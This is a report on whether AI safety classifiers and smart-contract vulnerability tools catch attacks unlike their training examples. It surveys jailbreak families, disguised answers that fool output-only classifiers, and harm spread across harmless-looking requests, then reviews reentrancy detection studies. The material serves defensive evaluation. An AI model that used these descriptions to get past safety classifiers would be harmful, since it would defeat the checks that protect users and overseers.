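# Do safety classifiers detect new kinds of attack? Evidence from jailbreak filters and smart-contract tools

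## What is a safety classifier, and when is an attack new to it?

A safety classifier, also called a filter or guardrail, is an AI system that screens the requests people send to a language model and the answers the model gives, and labels them as allowed or harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, describes classifiers as smaller automated systems that run during a conversation and stop the main model from responding when a request or an output looks dangerous. They are a second safeguard for models that developers also train to refuse harmful requests. Despite that training, users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should withhold.

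Developers build a classifier from examples, including past attacks. Will a classifier that does well on those examples also flag an attack unlike any of them? Security researchers have faced the same question with tools that search smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money) for known flaws. The answer depends largely on how the new attack differs from the examples. It could be a reworded prompt or a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to forbid.

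### Where classifiers sit

A classifier takes the least compute when it checks the request, before the main model has written anything. But the same request can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer, and the two need opposite labels, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes in discussing classifiers for answers. A classifier that checks the answer can wait until the answer is complete, as most openly available ones did when the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) appeared. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard instead labels each token (a word or part of a word) as the main model produces it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

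A classifier that reads only the answer can also be fooled. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system in which the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. To fix this, the newer system uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. People whom Anthropic recruited to attack the two systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older one and 2 in 226,000 against the newer. The newer system's rate is about half the older one's, but the difference could be luck, since the older rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in the second test. The stronger evidence for exchange classifiers seems to be the structural argument that some disguises work only on a classifier that sees just the request or just the answer.

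Exchange classifiers need more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen all traffic with a classifier that needs less. It passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger model, which makes the decision. Because a flag at the first stage leads only to a closer look, it matters less if that stage flags too much. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that adds almost no compute because it uses the main model's internal activations (the numbers that model computes while writing).

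After a classifier flags something, the system may refuse or add instructions that steer the model's answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a third option, handing the request to a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a way to review interactions afterwards, by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for signs of trouble across a whole account.

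### From a score to a decision

Underneath the label there is usually a number. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, writes out a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains how to get a score from it: take the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token of its verdict. The operator then picks a threshold τ, and the rule is

flag the text if P(harmful | text) ≥ τ.

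One system can have several thresholds. *PGuard* (2026) sets separate ones for requests and answers, and again for text with and without images. Cunningham and colleagues based τ for the exchange classifier on a refusal rate they considered tolerable, choosing the value at which the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

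Three measures describe how well the decisions come out. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, of which 20 are attacks (the numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 requests, 20 of which are attacks, and flags 16 of the attacks and 49 of the 980 harmless requests. Its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 16 of 65, or about 25%.

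Precision, unlike the other two measures, depends on how common attacks are. If 200 of the 1,000 requests are attacks, the same classifier flags 160 attacks and 40 harmless requests, and its precision rises to 80%. Attacks tend to make up a far larger share of test collections than of ordinary traffic. The independent benchmark in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) has 1,100 harmful items and 300 harmless ones, so an operator could learn very little about daily use from precision on such a set.

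Recall is informative only alongside the false-positive rate, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Researchers often report a summary called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless request. A classifier can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reports that the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 on English prompts, but its recall was 21.2% with the threshold at a false-positive rate of 1%.

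### Method and purpose

Misuse is the use of an AI model for harm, and a jailbreak is one method of achieving it. Misuse needs no jailbreak if the model simply complies, and someone may jailbreak a model for a purpose as minor as making it swear. Developers can train a classifier to recognise either jailbreaks or misuse, and Meta has published both kinds.

Prompt Guard 2 detects the method of an attack, while Llama Guard 4 and Anthropic's biology classifier detect its purpose. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on patterns and phrases common in jailbreak attempts, as Meta's *PromptGuard 2* explains. According to the model card, it labels a prompt malicious if the prompt contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". Llama Guard 4 sorts unsafe requests and answers by category of hazard, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.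 The developers of Anthropic's biology classifier write rules for which biological content to block and which to allow, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those examples.

A system's performance at detecting harm is poor evidence of its performance at detecting jailbreaks, and vice versa. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems, both small specialised classifiers and general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. They scored the detection of harm (11 categories) separately from the detection of jailbreaks (13 techniques). The best systems of both kinds detected 93–96% of harm cases, but on jailbreaks the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets.

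The distinction affects which attacks count as new, because an attack is new only relative to a particular classifier. An attack that uses a new method to cause an old harm is new to Prompt Guard, but need not be new to a classifier that scores the answer for harmful content, provided the answer is in plain language. An attacker can sometimes prevent that, as the disguised answers above show.

### Attack families

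An attack family is a group of attacks that share one strategy. The most important grouping for this report began with *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which sorted 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website into ten patterns under three headings: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, labelled newer prompts and added several patterns and a fourth heading, ethical appeal. Roughly, pretending changes the setting of a conversation but keeps its aim, while attention shifting changes both. Privilege escalation targets the restrictions directly, and ethical appeal gives the model a moral argument for breaking them.

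These families overlap. Liu and colleagues found pretending in 97% of their 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%. That means 76 prompts use pretending and 14 use privilege escalation, so at least 12 use both. A classifier whose training data contained no prompts labelled "privilege escalation" might still have been trained on many that use pretending, as most privilege escalation prompts do.

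There is also no agreed list of attack families. BELLS-O groups its 13 techniques under three different headings, one of them mostly for disguised text, such as encodings and rare languages. Hawkins and colleagues excluded non-English prompts and seemingly random strings from their analysis. Whether an attack belongs to a new family therefore depends partly on which list is used.

### Four degrees of novelty

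With those cautions, an attack is known if its family was in the developers' training or test data for the classifier. All other attacks are new to some degree, and it helps to distinguish four degrees.

1. New wording within a known family. The strategy is in the data and this particular prompt is not.

2. A new family. The strategy itself is missing from the data. Hawkins and colleagues use "novel jailbreak" in this sense.

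3. A new kind of harm. Most leading guardrails work from a fixed list of violations that developers settle during training, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a classifier that can take on other lists. *ProGuard* (2025) tries another way out: when an unsafe item fits none of the known categories, the model marks it as outside the list and proposes a name for it. The harm need not be new to the world. In a July 2026 post on its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic puts fraud and scams without a hacking element outside their scope, and leaves some such topics to separate classifiers.

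4. Harm spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's example is the automated influence operation, which may look like a violation "only in aggregate".

The fourth degree is the odd one out. If each request really is harmless taken singly, a classifier that scores requests one at a time can give the correct label every time and still miss the harm. More training examples of the same sort would not help it. It would need a wider view, such as the account-level summaries that Anthropic uses. (Splitting one harmful request into pieces within a single conversation is a milder case, since an exchange classifier at least has all the pieces in front of it.)

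### What a random split measures

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle a collection of labelled prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest. No test prompt appears in the training part, so the test attacks are unseen, but only in the first degree.

If a family has *n* examples and the tester randomly sets aside a share *s* of the data for testing, the chance that the whole family lands in the test set is about *sⁿ*. Ethical appeal, one of the smaller families that Hawkins and colleagues tested, had ten hand-labelled examples. With a fifth of the data set aside, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. In practice, all but very small families end up in both the training and test sets, so a test prompt is new only in its wording.

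Repeating the random split does not change this. Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested each of their models on 30 different random splits. The best, built on the small language model BERT, had an average recall of 98.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The small deviation shows that the result did not depend on one lucky split, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a family missing from the collection, because all 30 splits mixed the same families. The test prompts may be even less new than the first degree implies. Hawkins and colleagues added reworded copies of prompts to their data, made by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. Their description does not make clear whether they did this before splitting the data. If they did, near-duplicates of one prompt could appear in both the training and test sets.

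A subtler leak occurs when training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 in all, and trained probes to distinguish the two kinds. Under cross-validation, which is a random split repeated so that each part of the data serves once as the test, AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Prompts contain clues to their source, which partly explains the drop. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those sources was enough to label the prompt. This cannot fully explain the drop, because it was still 12.5 points on five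 datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

The dataset Fomin held out will often have contained attack strategies that were also in the other datasets, so the drop does not measure performance on new families of attack, the second degree of novelty. If anything, it suggests that random splits overstate performance on the first degree, new wordings of familiar strategies, because these were harder to detect when they came from an unfamiliar source.

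Testing for the second degree requires a held-out family test, in which all examples of one family are kept out of training and used only for testing. Hawkins and colleagues also ran one, and recall was lowest for ethical appeal, the strategy least like the rest. The same method can test for the third degree if the tester holds out a category of harm. No division of the data can test for the fourth as long as each item is a single request with its own label.

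## What did the 2023 smart-contract study find, and how firm is it?

Attackers have already exploited smart contracts using variants of a well-known flaw that the available tools missed, which is the situation a held-out family test imitates. In *Turn the Rudder*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran five detection tools on contracts from Ethereum, the leading blockchain for smart contracts. They looked for reentrancy, a flaw that lets an outside program call back into a contract before the contract has updated its records. Nearly all of the tools' warnings were false, and the tools gave no warning about the contracts exploited in eight real attacks. The evidence for the false warnings is strong, but the evidence on the eight attacks, which matters more for whether tools detect new kinds of attack, is much weaker.

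### How reentrancy works

Zheng and colleagues explain the flaw with a contract that works like a simple bank. It keeps a record of how much ether (Ethereum's currency) each user has on deposit. Its withdrawal function has three steps:

1. Check that the user's recorded balance covers the request.
2. Send the ether.
3. Subtract the amount from the recorded balance.

The flaw is that the contract pays before it updates the record. On Ethereum, the user may be another contract with a fallback function, which is code that runs automatically when ether arrives. Step 2 can therefore hand control to the user's code. If that code requests another withdrawal, the bank contract goes back to step 1 while the record still shows the full balance.

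Suppose the attacker has deposited 1 ether and everyone else has deposited 99. The attacker withdraws 1 ether, and the fallback function immediately calls the withdrawal function again. Step 3 has not run yet, so the recorded balance is still 1 and the check passes. This can repeat until the contract is empty. The best-known case is the 2016 attack on the DAO, an investment fund built as a smart contract, which lost about $150 million.

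Developers can prevent this by swapping steps 2 and 3, so that the balance is already lower when a second request arrives. They can also add a lock that rejects any new call until the current one has finished. In Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, they can also send payments with `transfer()` or `send()` instead of `call.value()`, which lets the recipient run a substantial amount of code. `transfer()` and `send()` allow only 2,300 units of gas (the unit in which Ethereum meters computation), which is too little to call back into the contract.

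A more general definition comes from Ressi, Spanò and colleagues (2026), in *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs*. Let σₙ be the state of a contract after *n* nested calls to a function, and σ′ₙ its state after *n* separate calls, one after another. The contract is vulnerable if

σₙ ≠ σ′ₙ.

In the bank example, every nested withdrawal pays out, but if the two withdrawals were made separately, the second would fail the check. The definition does not mention `call.value()`, and any step that hands control to outside code could cause the same problem.

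### What the tools look for

The tools use simpler rules, and each tool's rule is different. Ressi and colleagues had to read some of the tools' code to learn the rules. Mythril, a commercial tool, flags a call that passes on more than 2,300 units of gas and is followed by a change to the contract's stored data. Securify flags a change to stored data that depends on an earlier outside call. Oyente, one of the oldest tools, checks whether the conditions for reaching a call would still hold if the function ran again from inside that call. Zheng and colleagues tested these three along with Sailfish, which searches for inconsistencies in a contract's stored data, and Smartian, which runs a contract on many generated inputs.

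All of this resembles the bank example, where the contract makes an outside call before an update that should have come first. A rule that looks for this pattern can also match code that is safe, for instance because only the contract's owner can run it.

Zheng and colleagues also had to decide which warnings to count as reentrancy, since some tools have no warning by that name. For Mythril they counted "External Call To User-Supplied Address" and "State access after external call". For the second version of Securify they counted four warnings, including "Benign Reentrancy". They reasonably based these choices on the tools' papers, code and output. The choices probably made the tools look worse, though, since a developer who reads "benign" would not expect a serious flaw.

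### 21,212 flagged contracts and 34 flaws

On October 13, 2021, Zheng and colleagues collected all 230,548 contracts whose source code was available on Etherscan, a site for browsing Ethereum. Removing duplicates left 139,424. They gave each tool two minutes per contract and ran both versions of Securify because they support different versions of Solidity. At least one tool successfully analysed each of 123,215 contracts, and together the tools flagged 21,212 of them.

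The researchers then had students check the flagged contracts by hand. They trained 59 students, gave them two weeks to study further, and tested them on 15 contracts, five of which had the flaw. The 48 students with perfect scores worked in pairs, and each pair reviewed about 884 contracts. Across all pairs, both students found a flaw in 97 contracts, neither found one in 20,626, and the two disagreed about 489.

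Two PhD students with experience in contract security then reviewed this work. They checked a random 377 of the 20,626 contracts that the pairs had cleared and found no mistakes. But both disagreed with the label on 83 of the 97 supposedly flawed contracts. They therefore re-examined all 586 contracts that either student in a pair had marked as flawed, and settled on 34 real cases.

| Tool | Contracts analysed | Flagged | Real flaws | Precision |
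|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyente | 56,939 | 513 | 25 | 4.9% |
| Mythril | 81,346 | 15,500 | 26 | 0.17% |
| Securify, version 1 | 62,639 | 2,387 | 15 | 0.63% |
| Securify, version 2 | 20,375 | 2,492 | 3 | 0.12% |
| Smartian | 100,245 | 22 | 7 | 31.8% |
| Sailfish | 65,806 | 2,289 | 19 | 0.83% |
| Any tool | 123,215 | 21,212 | 34 | 0.16% |

Overall precision was 0.16%, or one real flaw for every 624 flagged contracts. Mythril accounted for 73% of the flagged contracts, so the overall figure mostly reflects Mythril's precision. Smartian was far more precise, but it found only 7 of the 34 flaws.

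Zheng and colleagues report a false positive rate of more than 99.8%, by which they mean the share of flags that were wrong. The usual false-positive rate, the share of sound contracts that the tools flagged, was about 17%. The two numbers differ so much because real flaws were rare. Even if the tools had wrongly flagged only 1% of sound contracts and found all 34 flaws, their precision, the share of flags that were correct, would have been under 3%. Precision was low partly because few Ethereum developers still made this mistake by 2021, but a 17% rate of false alarms is also high.

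The researchers examined the causes of 392 false alarms. In about 55% of them, the contract restricted who could call the function or which outside contract it would call, or it had a lock. In 117 cases, nothing in the contract changed after the outside call, so calling back in would have achieved nothing. *Uncover the Premeditated Attacks* (2024) repeats the 99.8% figure and attributes it to protections that the tools overlook, "such as the reentrancy lock". But overlooked locks caused only 6 of the 392 false alarms, while overlooked limits on who could call the function caused 178.

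All 34 real flaws involved `call.value()`. Remix, Ethereum's official programming environment, warned of 20 of them by checking only the order of steps. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the specialised tools add little. The evidence for that is weak, because they ran Remix only on the 34 flawed contracts and did not measure how often it warns about sound ones.

### The eight attacks

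Zheng and colleagues looked for real attacks in a public list kept by the security company SlowMist. They found eight reentrancy attacks on Ethereum between April 2020 and April 2022, with total losses of about $58 million.

| Project | Date | Loss | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | April 2020 | $3.5 million | Token standard |
| Lendf.Me | April 2020 | $25 million | Token standard |
| Akropolis | November 2020 | $2 million | Flash loan |
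| OUSD | November 2020 | $8 million | Flash loan |
| DeFiPie | July 2021 | $0.1 million | Flash loan |
| Cream Finance | August 2021 | $18 million | Flash loan |
| Bacon Protocol | March 2022 | $1 million | Logic error |
| Revest Finance | March 2022 | $0.1 million | Token standard |

Three of the attacks exploited poor designs around token standards, which are shared specifications for digital assets other than ether. Under some of these standards, a token transfer can run code belonging to one of the parties, so a contract can lose control even when it is not paying out ether. Four attacks combined reentrancy with a flash loan, which is a loan without collateral that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The loan gave the attacker enough capital to distort key values in the contract. In the attack on Bacon Protocol, a logic error in the lending function let the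 attacker obtain more lending credit than they had paid for.

These attacks are harder to spot than a withdrawal function with two steps in the wrong order. Two professional teams had audited the Akropolis contract, and neither found the problem. But some of the attacks are closer to the textbook case than others. Zheng and colleagues trace the Revest attack to a contract that did not strictly follow the safe order of steps when it transferred tokens, which is the same mistake as in the bank example, with a token transfer in place of the payment.

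Not all of the attacks came after the tools. Six of the eight were already public when Sailfish appeared in 2022. Those six were new to a detector only if its developers had not built such cases into its rules.

Zheng and colleagues reported that the tools found no issues in any of the attacked contracts. They concluded that existing work on reentrancy detection has "very limited capability" and that researchers should look for patterns other than those related to `call.value()`.

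### How much can zero out of eight show?

Suppose the tools detect attacks of this kind with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that they miss all of *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a run of misses unlikely, so the misses set an upper limit on *p*. The usual limit is the value at which the run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

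For *n* = 8, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true detection rate is 31%. The best single estimate from these data is still zero, and the bound doesn't mean that 31% is likely. But a true rate of 10% would produce eight misses in a row 43% of the time, so it is consistent with these data.

The tools flagged 17% of all the contracts they could analyse. Flagging contracts at random at that rate would miss all eight attacked contracts 22% of the time. The eight misses therefore can't show that the tools did worse than random flagging on these contracts, but they make it unlikely that the tools did much better.

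The bound of 31% also assumes that the eight attacks are independent, which they are not. Uniswap and Lendf.Me were attacked in the same month through weaknesses in how they used the same token standard, ERC777, and a tool that misses one attack will probably miss the other. Counting each of the three groups as one case gives *n* = 3 and raises the bound to 63%. This may be too pessimistic, since the attacks within a group differed. The groups also overlap, because the flash-loan attack on Cream Finance exploited a weakness in a token contract. A fair bound is probably between 31% and 63%.

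| Misses in a row | Upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

*Reentrancy Redux* (Liu, Xi and Pattabiraman, 2025) analysed 73 real reentrancy attacks from 2016 to 2024 on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. If the five tools had missed all 73, and the attacks were independent, the bound would be 4%.

The eight cases do not include a 2022 attack on Fei Protocol that cost $80 million, more than the eight attacks together. Zheng and colleagues mention it in their introduction to reentrancy, and Immunefi's *The Ultimate Guide To Reentrancy* also counts it as reentrancy. They do not explain why it is absent from their table. With so few cases, adding this one would lower the bound to 28% if it was missed, or raise it to 43% if it was detected.

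### Did the tools read the attacked contracts?

A tool can miss an attack because its rule does not cover that attack or because it failed to analyse the contract. Zheng and colleagues do not report tool-by-tool results for the eight attacks. They also do not give each contract's Solidity version or say which tools finished their analysis, so readers cannot distinguish a crash from a completed analysis that found no problem.

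This is plausible because several of the tools could barely process newer code. The table shows the share of contracts in the main collection that each tool could analyse, for three ranges of Solidity versions.

| Tool | Before 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyente | 83% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Mythril | 59% | 61% | 48% |
| Securify, version 1 | 71% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Securify, version 2 | under 1% | 18% | under 1% |
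| Smartian | 87% | 62% | 21% |
| Sailfish | 64% | 19% | under 1% |
| Any tool | 97% | 83% | 59% |

Only Mythril and Smartian had much chance of giving a result for a contract in version 0.8, so a miss attributed to "five tools" could mean that two, one or none of them gave a result and missed the flaw. The time limit also led to missing results, since Mythril exported none for 15,778 contracts in the main collection.

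The results for the eight attacks do not show whether a tool missed an attack because it could not parse a new version of the language, which calls for maintenance, or because it parsed the contract and reported no problem, which calls for a different rule. The reason hardly matters to someone who relies on the tool, since they lose money either way, but it matters a good deal for the claim that detectors recognise only the pattern they were built for.

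### Do the tools detect only `call.value()`?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tools "can only detect the reentrancy issues caused by call.value()" because all 34 confirmed flaws were of this kind. But all 34 came from contracts that the tools had flagged. Nobody searched the roughly 102,000 contracts that the tools analysed and did not flag, or the 16,209 that no tool could analyse. The study would have missed any other kinds of reentrancy in those contracts, so recall cannot be computed.

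The tools can still be compared with one another. Mythril found 26 of the 34 flaws and Oyente found 25. On average, nearly three of the six programs (counting the two versions of Securify separately) flagged each flaw. These shares overstate recall, because the 34 don't include any flaw that every tool missed. The overlap suggests that the tools mostly found the same flaws.

The false alarms are evidence against a strict reading of the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues print two functions that the tools flagged because of token transfers, although the code shown contains no `call.value()`. Both functions were safe, one because of a lock and the other because the token's address was fixed. So at least some of the rules do respond to other outside calls. Ressi and colleagues point out that, on Ethereum, a low-level payment call and an ordinary call to another contract compile to the same machine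 instruction. A tool that reads compiled code could therefore, in principle, apply its rule to both.

If the tools flagged token transfers, some of those contracts might have had a real token-based flaw that the reviewers failed to recognise. Before the review, the two PhD students had taught the other students two patterns of real reentrancy and five patterns of false alarm. Reviewers with that training would be good at dismissing familiar false alarms, but perhaps less good at spotting unfamiliar kinds of flaw. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have missed issues outside their training. The PhD students checked only a sample of the cleared contracts, and they had designed the training themselves, so they might have missed the same flaws.

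An earlier paper, *Sereum* (2018), gives better support for the idea of a blind spot. It presented three patterns of reentrancy that the leading tools of the time, including Oyente and Securify, either missed or detected imprecisely. The researchers wrote vulnerable contracts for each pattern and published the code, so it is clear what the tools should have found. The paper appeared about sixteen months before the first of the eight attacks.

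The choice of tools also limits the conclusion. An apparently earlier manuscript of *Turn the Rudder*, on co-author Neng Zhang's website, lists the popular tool Slither among those left out. The stated reason is that such tools either do not work on Solidity code or cannot identify the faulty function, but neither seems true of Slither. Ressi and colleagues list it as a tool that works on source code, and other researchers have used it to pick out suspect functions. Its reentrancy rules are also broader than most, with five variants. It is not known whether Slither would have flagged any of the eight contracts.

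### How reliable are the 34?

The low precision figure depends on the reviewers having cleared the right contracts. A check of 377 of them found no mistakes. By the same formula used for zero detections, this means with 95% confidence that at most 0.8% of the cleared contracts had a flaw, or about 163 of the 20,626. Adding all of those to the 34 would raise precision to 0.9%, so more than 99% of the tools' warnings would still be wrong.

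The students' own disagreements suggest that they missed a few. At most 14 or so of the 34 flaws can have come from the 97 contracts that both students in a pair marked, since the PhD students rejected the other 83. At least 20 must then have come from contracts where one student saw a problem and the partner did not. If two equally skilled reviewers work independently, the expected number of flaws that both miss is

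(flaws found by exactly one)² / (4 × flaws found by both) = 20² / (4 × 14) ≈ 7.

Students who had sat through the same training probably shared some blind spots, which would make the real number higher.

Later corrections support the same conclusion. The published data listed 41 flawed contracts by the time Yashavant, Chavda and colleagues (2024) examined it in *SCRUBD*. They found exact copies of some of the flawed functions in contracts marked as sound, and reported five of them. Zheng and colleagues confirmed the errors, and the count rose to 46. Yashavant and colleagues then found 71 more exact copies in contracts marked as sound. These are only potentially flawed, because the rest of a contract can make a function safe. Even if all 71 were real flaws in separate contracts, precision would be about 0.6%.

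Some safe code was also labelled as flawed. Yashavant and colleagues found one function with that label that only approved callers could run. Ressi and colleagues rechecked 145 supposedly flawed contracts from three collections, including the one from Zheng and colleagues, and relabelled 28 as safe. They give no separate figure for that collection.

The flaws' lack of variety is a bigger weakness than their small number. When Yashavant and colleagues removed copies and near-copies from the 46 flawed functions, 14 distinct ones remained. The finding that every confirmed flaw involved `call.value()` therefore rests on roughly 14 pieces of code, several of which appear repeatedly. This repetition also weakens Remix's result of 20 warnings out of 34, since a program that recognises one copy will usually recognise the others.

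The figures for individual tools are less reliable than the total. The manuscript on Zhang's website lists 31 real flaws and the published paper lists 34, which hardly changes overall precision. But the number of real flaws found by Sailfish is 1 in the manuscript and 19 in the published paper. Three additional flaws cannot account for that difference, and the paper does not explain it. Ranking the tools by these numbers would give quite different results for the two versions.

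Lee and Zhang (2024), in *Detection Tools in Smart Contracts*, set out to repeat the study with the same five tools and the same 139,424 contracts. In their abstract, they say they expected broad agreement with the original but report no measured result. A rerun on those contracts would mainly test the finding about false alarms, for which the original evidence is already strong. Testing the claim about new attacks would require rerunning the tools on the attacked contracts and recording which tools finished and what each one reported.

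## Did later studies of smart-contract tools confirm the finding?

Later studies mostly confirm the finding for the tools that Zheng and colleagues tested. When other researchers ran those tools and one more on 159 contracts that attackers had targeted, the tools flagged only 18. But in another study, Slither, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, found the flaw behind 11 of 13 reentrancy attacks. Fixed rules can therefore detect at least some real attacks, which leaves open why most of the tools did not.

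### Variants that tools missed in 2018

The three variants in *Sereum* have the same fault as the bank example, an outside call before an update that should have come first. In cross-function reentrancy, the attacker calls back into a different function of the same contract. In delegated reentrancy, the outside call is in a separate library contract whose code the victim uses. In create-based reentrancy, the outside call happens while the victim is creating a new contract.

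Oyente missed all three variants. Securify flagged the cross-function variant, and Mythril flagged the cross-function and create-based ones, but only because their rules were very broad. (The paper is inconsistent about Mythril, since it also states that no existing tool detected the create-based variant.) Neither tool checked whether a late change to stored data could do harm. Securify's rule flagged 5.8% of the 24,594 contracts its developers tried it on. A broad rule can cover a variant that its developers never considered, but it also produces many false alarms.

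The delegated variant is a problem for any tool that reads a contract's code in advance, because the library may be unknown at that point and may change later. The researchers therefore built Sereum to watch transactions as they run. It works in three steps:

1. When outside code calls back into a contract, Sereum records which stored values influence the contract's decisions during that nested call.
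2. It locks those values.
3. If the original call then tries to change a locked value, Sereum cancels the whole transaction.

Sereum detected test attacks on all three variants. The researchers also replayed about 78 million past transactions, of which Sereum flagged 49,080. They report a false-positive rate of 0.06%, but only 2,337 of the flagged transactions belonged to confirmed attacks, so precision was about 5%. The flags came from 16 distinct contracts, and the researchers could confirm attacks on two. One was the DAO, and the other was a contract that its own developers had drained after discovering the flaw.

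### 159 contracts that attackers targeted

An attacker usually needs a contract too, to receive the outside call and call back in. *Uncover the Premeditated Attacks* presents BlockWatchdog, a tool that searches for these attacking contracts instead of flawed ones. It traces calls from one contract to the next and checks whether the first contract can get itself called and then re-enter its target. Out of 421,889 Ethereum contracts, it reported 253 as attackers. A manual check confirmed 113 of them, which had targeted 159 other contracts.

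The researchers then ran seven detection tools on the 159 targets. Six were the programs from the 2023 study, counting the two versions of Securify separately, and the seventh was NFTGuard. Sailfish flagged 17 targets and Mythril flagged one. The other five flagged none.

This is a better test of recall than the 34 flaws in the 2023 study, which all came from contracts that the tools had already flagged. Here the attackers' behaviour determined which contracts were tested, so a flaw that every tool missed could still be counted. The test is also larger than the eight attacks and depends less on publicity, because 40 of the attacking contracts had not been reported before. If the targets were independent, 18 out of 159 would put the tools' combined detection rate between about 7% and 17%, with 95% confidence. The eight misses in 2023 were compatible with any rate up to 31%. The two results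 are consistent, since tools that detect 11% of attacks would miss eight in a row 38% of the time.

The targets are not fully independent, though, because nine of the attacking contracts targeted the same project, Cream Finance. The set also depends on what BlockWatchdog can find, which missed three of 18 known attacking contracts in a separate test. Nineteen of the attacks failed, so some targets may not have had a usable flaw for the tools to detect.

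The paper gives three reasons for the misses. Many attackers took tokens, while most of the tools focus on payments in ether. Some attacks went through functions that a project's developers had defined themselves, which no general rule covers. Others used read-only reentrancy, in which the attacker exploits a briefly outdated value without changing anything in the contract that reports it. Tools that look for a late change to stored data have trouble detecting these attacks. All three are gaps in the rules. Some misses could also be failed runs, as in the 2023 study, but the paper does not count those separately.

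The headline loss of $908.6 million is an unreliable measure of how serious the misses were. One attack, on Visor Finance, accounts for $904 million of it, but another table in the same paper lists the loss from that attack as $8.2 million. With the smaller figure, the total would be about $13 million.

### 127 attacks of every kind

In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2024) tested Slither, which BlockWatchdog's developers did not test, along with Mythril, Oyente, ConFuzzius and Solhint. They ran the five tools on the contracts involved in 127 high-impact attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have caught 11 of the attacks, or about 9%, which accounted for $149 million of the losses.

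Most of the misses occurred because none of the tools had a rule for the kind of flaw involved. This was true of 95 of the 127 attacks, which accounted for 88% of the losses. The most common cause, in 42 attacks, was a missing piece of logic or a missing check. In another 29, the attacker manipulated a price that the contract relied on. Other attacks used fake token contracts or unsafe connections to other projects. A tool can't easily detect a missing check without a description of what the contract is supposed to do. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest that tools which work from a human-written specification might have prevented 47 attacks. They did not run such tools, however, and 47 is the number of attacks caused by missing checks or faulty logic, so it is best read as an upper limit.

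That leaves 32 attacks for which at least one tool had a relevant rule. All 11 detections were among the set's 13 reentrancy attacks. The tools caught none of the other 19 or so. Solhint warned of one of the other flaws in five attacked contracts, but all five warnings were wrong.

Slither caught all 11 attacks and accounts for nearly all of the 85% reentrancy detection rate that seems to contradict the 2023 finding. Mythril caught one of the same 11 and Oyente caught none, so the two tools that appear in both studies did badly in both. Two of the researchers independently checked each detection, so Slither is unlikely to have flagged the right contracts for the wrong flaws. However, it also reported 69 other reentrancy issues that did not match the flaw an attacker had used.

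Slither's 11 detections are limited evidence. With only 13 attacks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. Chaliasos and colleagues used the latest version of each tool, so some detection rules may be newer than the attacks. They also classified eight attacks under incompatible token standards, and Zheng and colleagues might have called some of these reentrancy. *Efficiently Detecting Reentrancy Vulnerabilities in Complex Smart Contracts* (2024) cites a much less favourable test on real-world contracts, in which most of five tools detected under 11% of reentrancy flaws. Slither was one of the five, but it may have been an exception.

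### How the attacks changed

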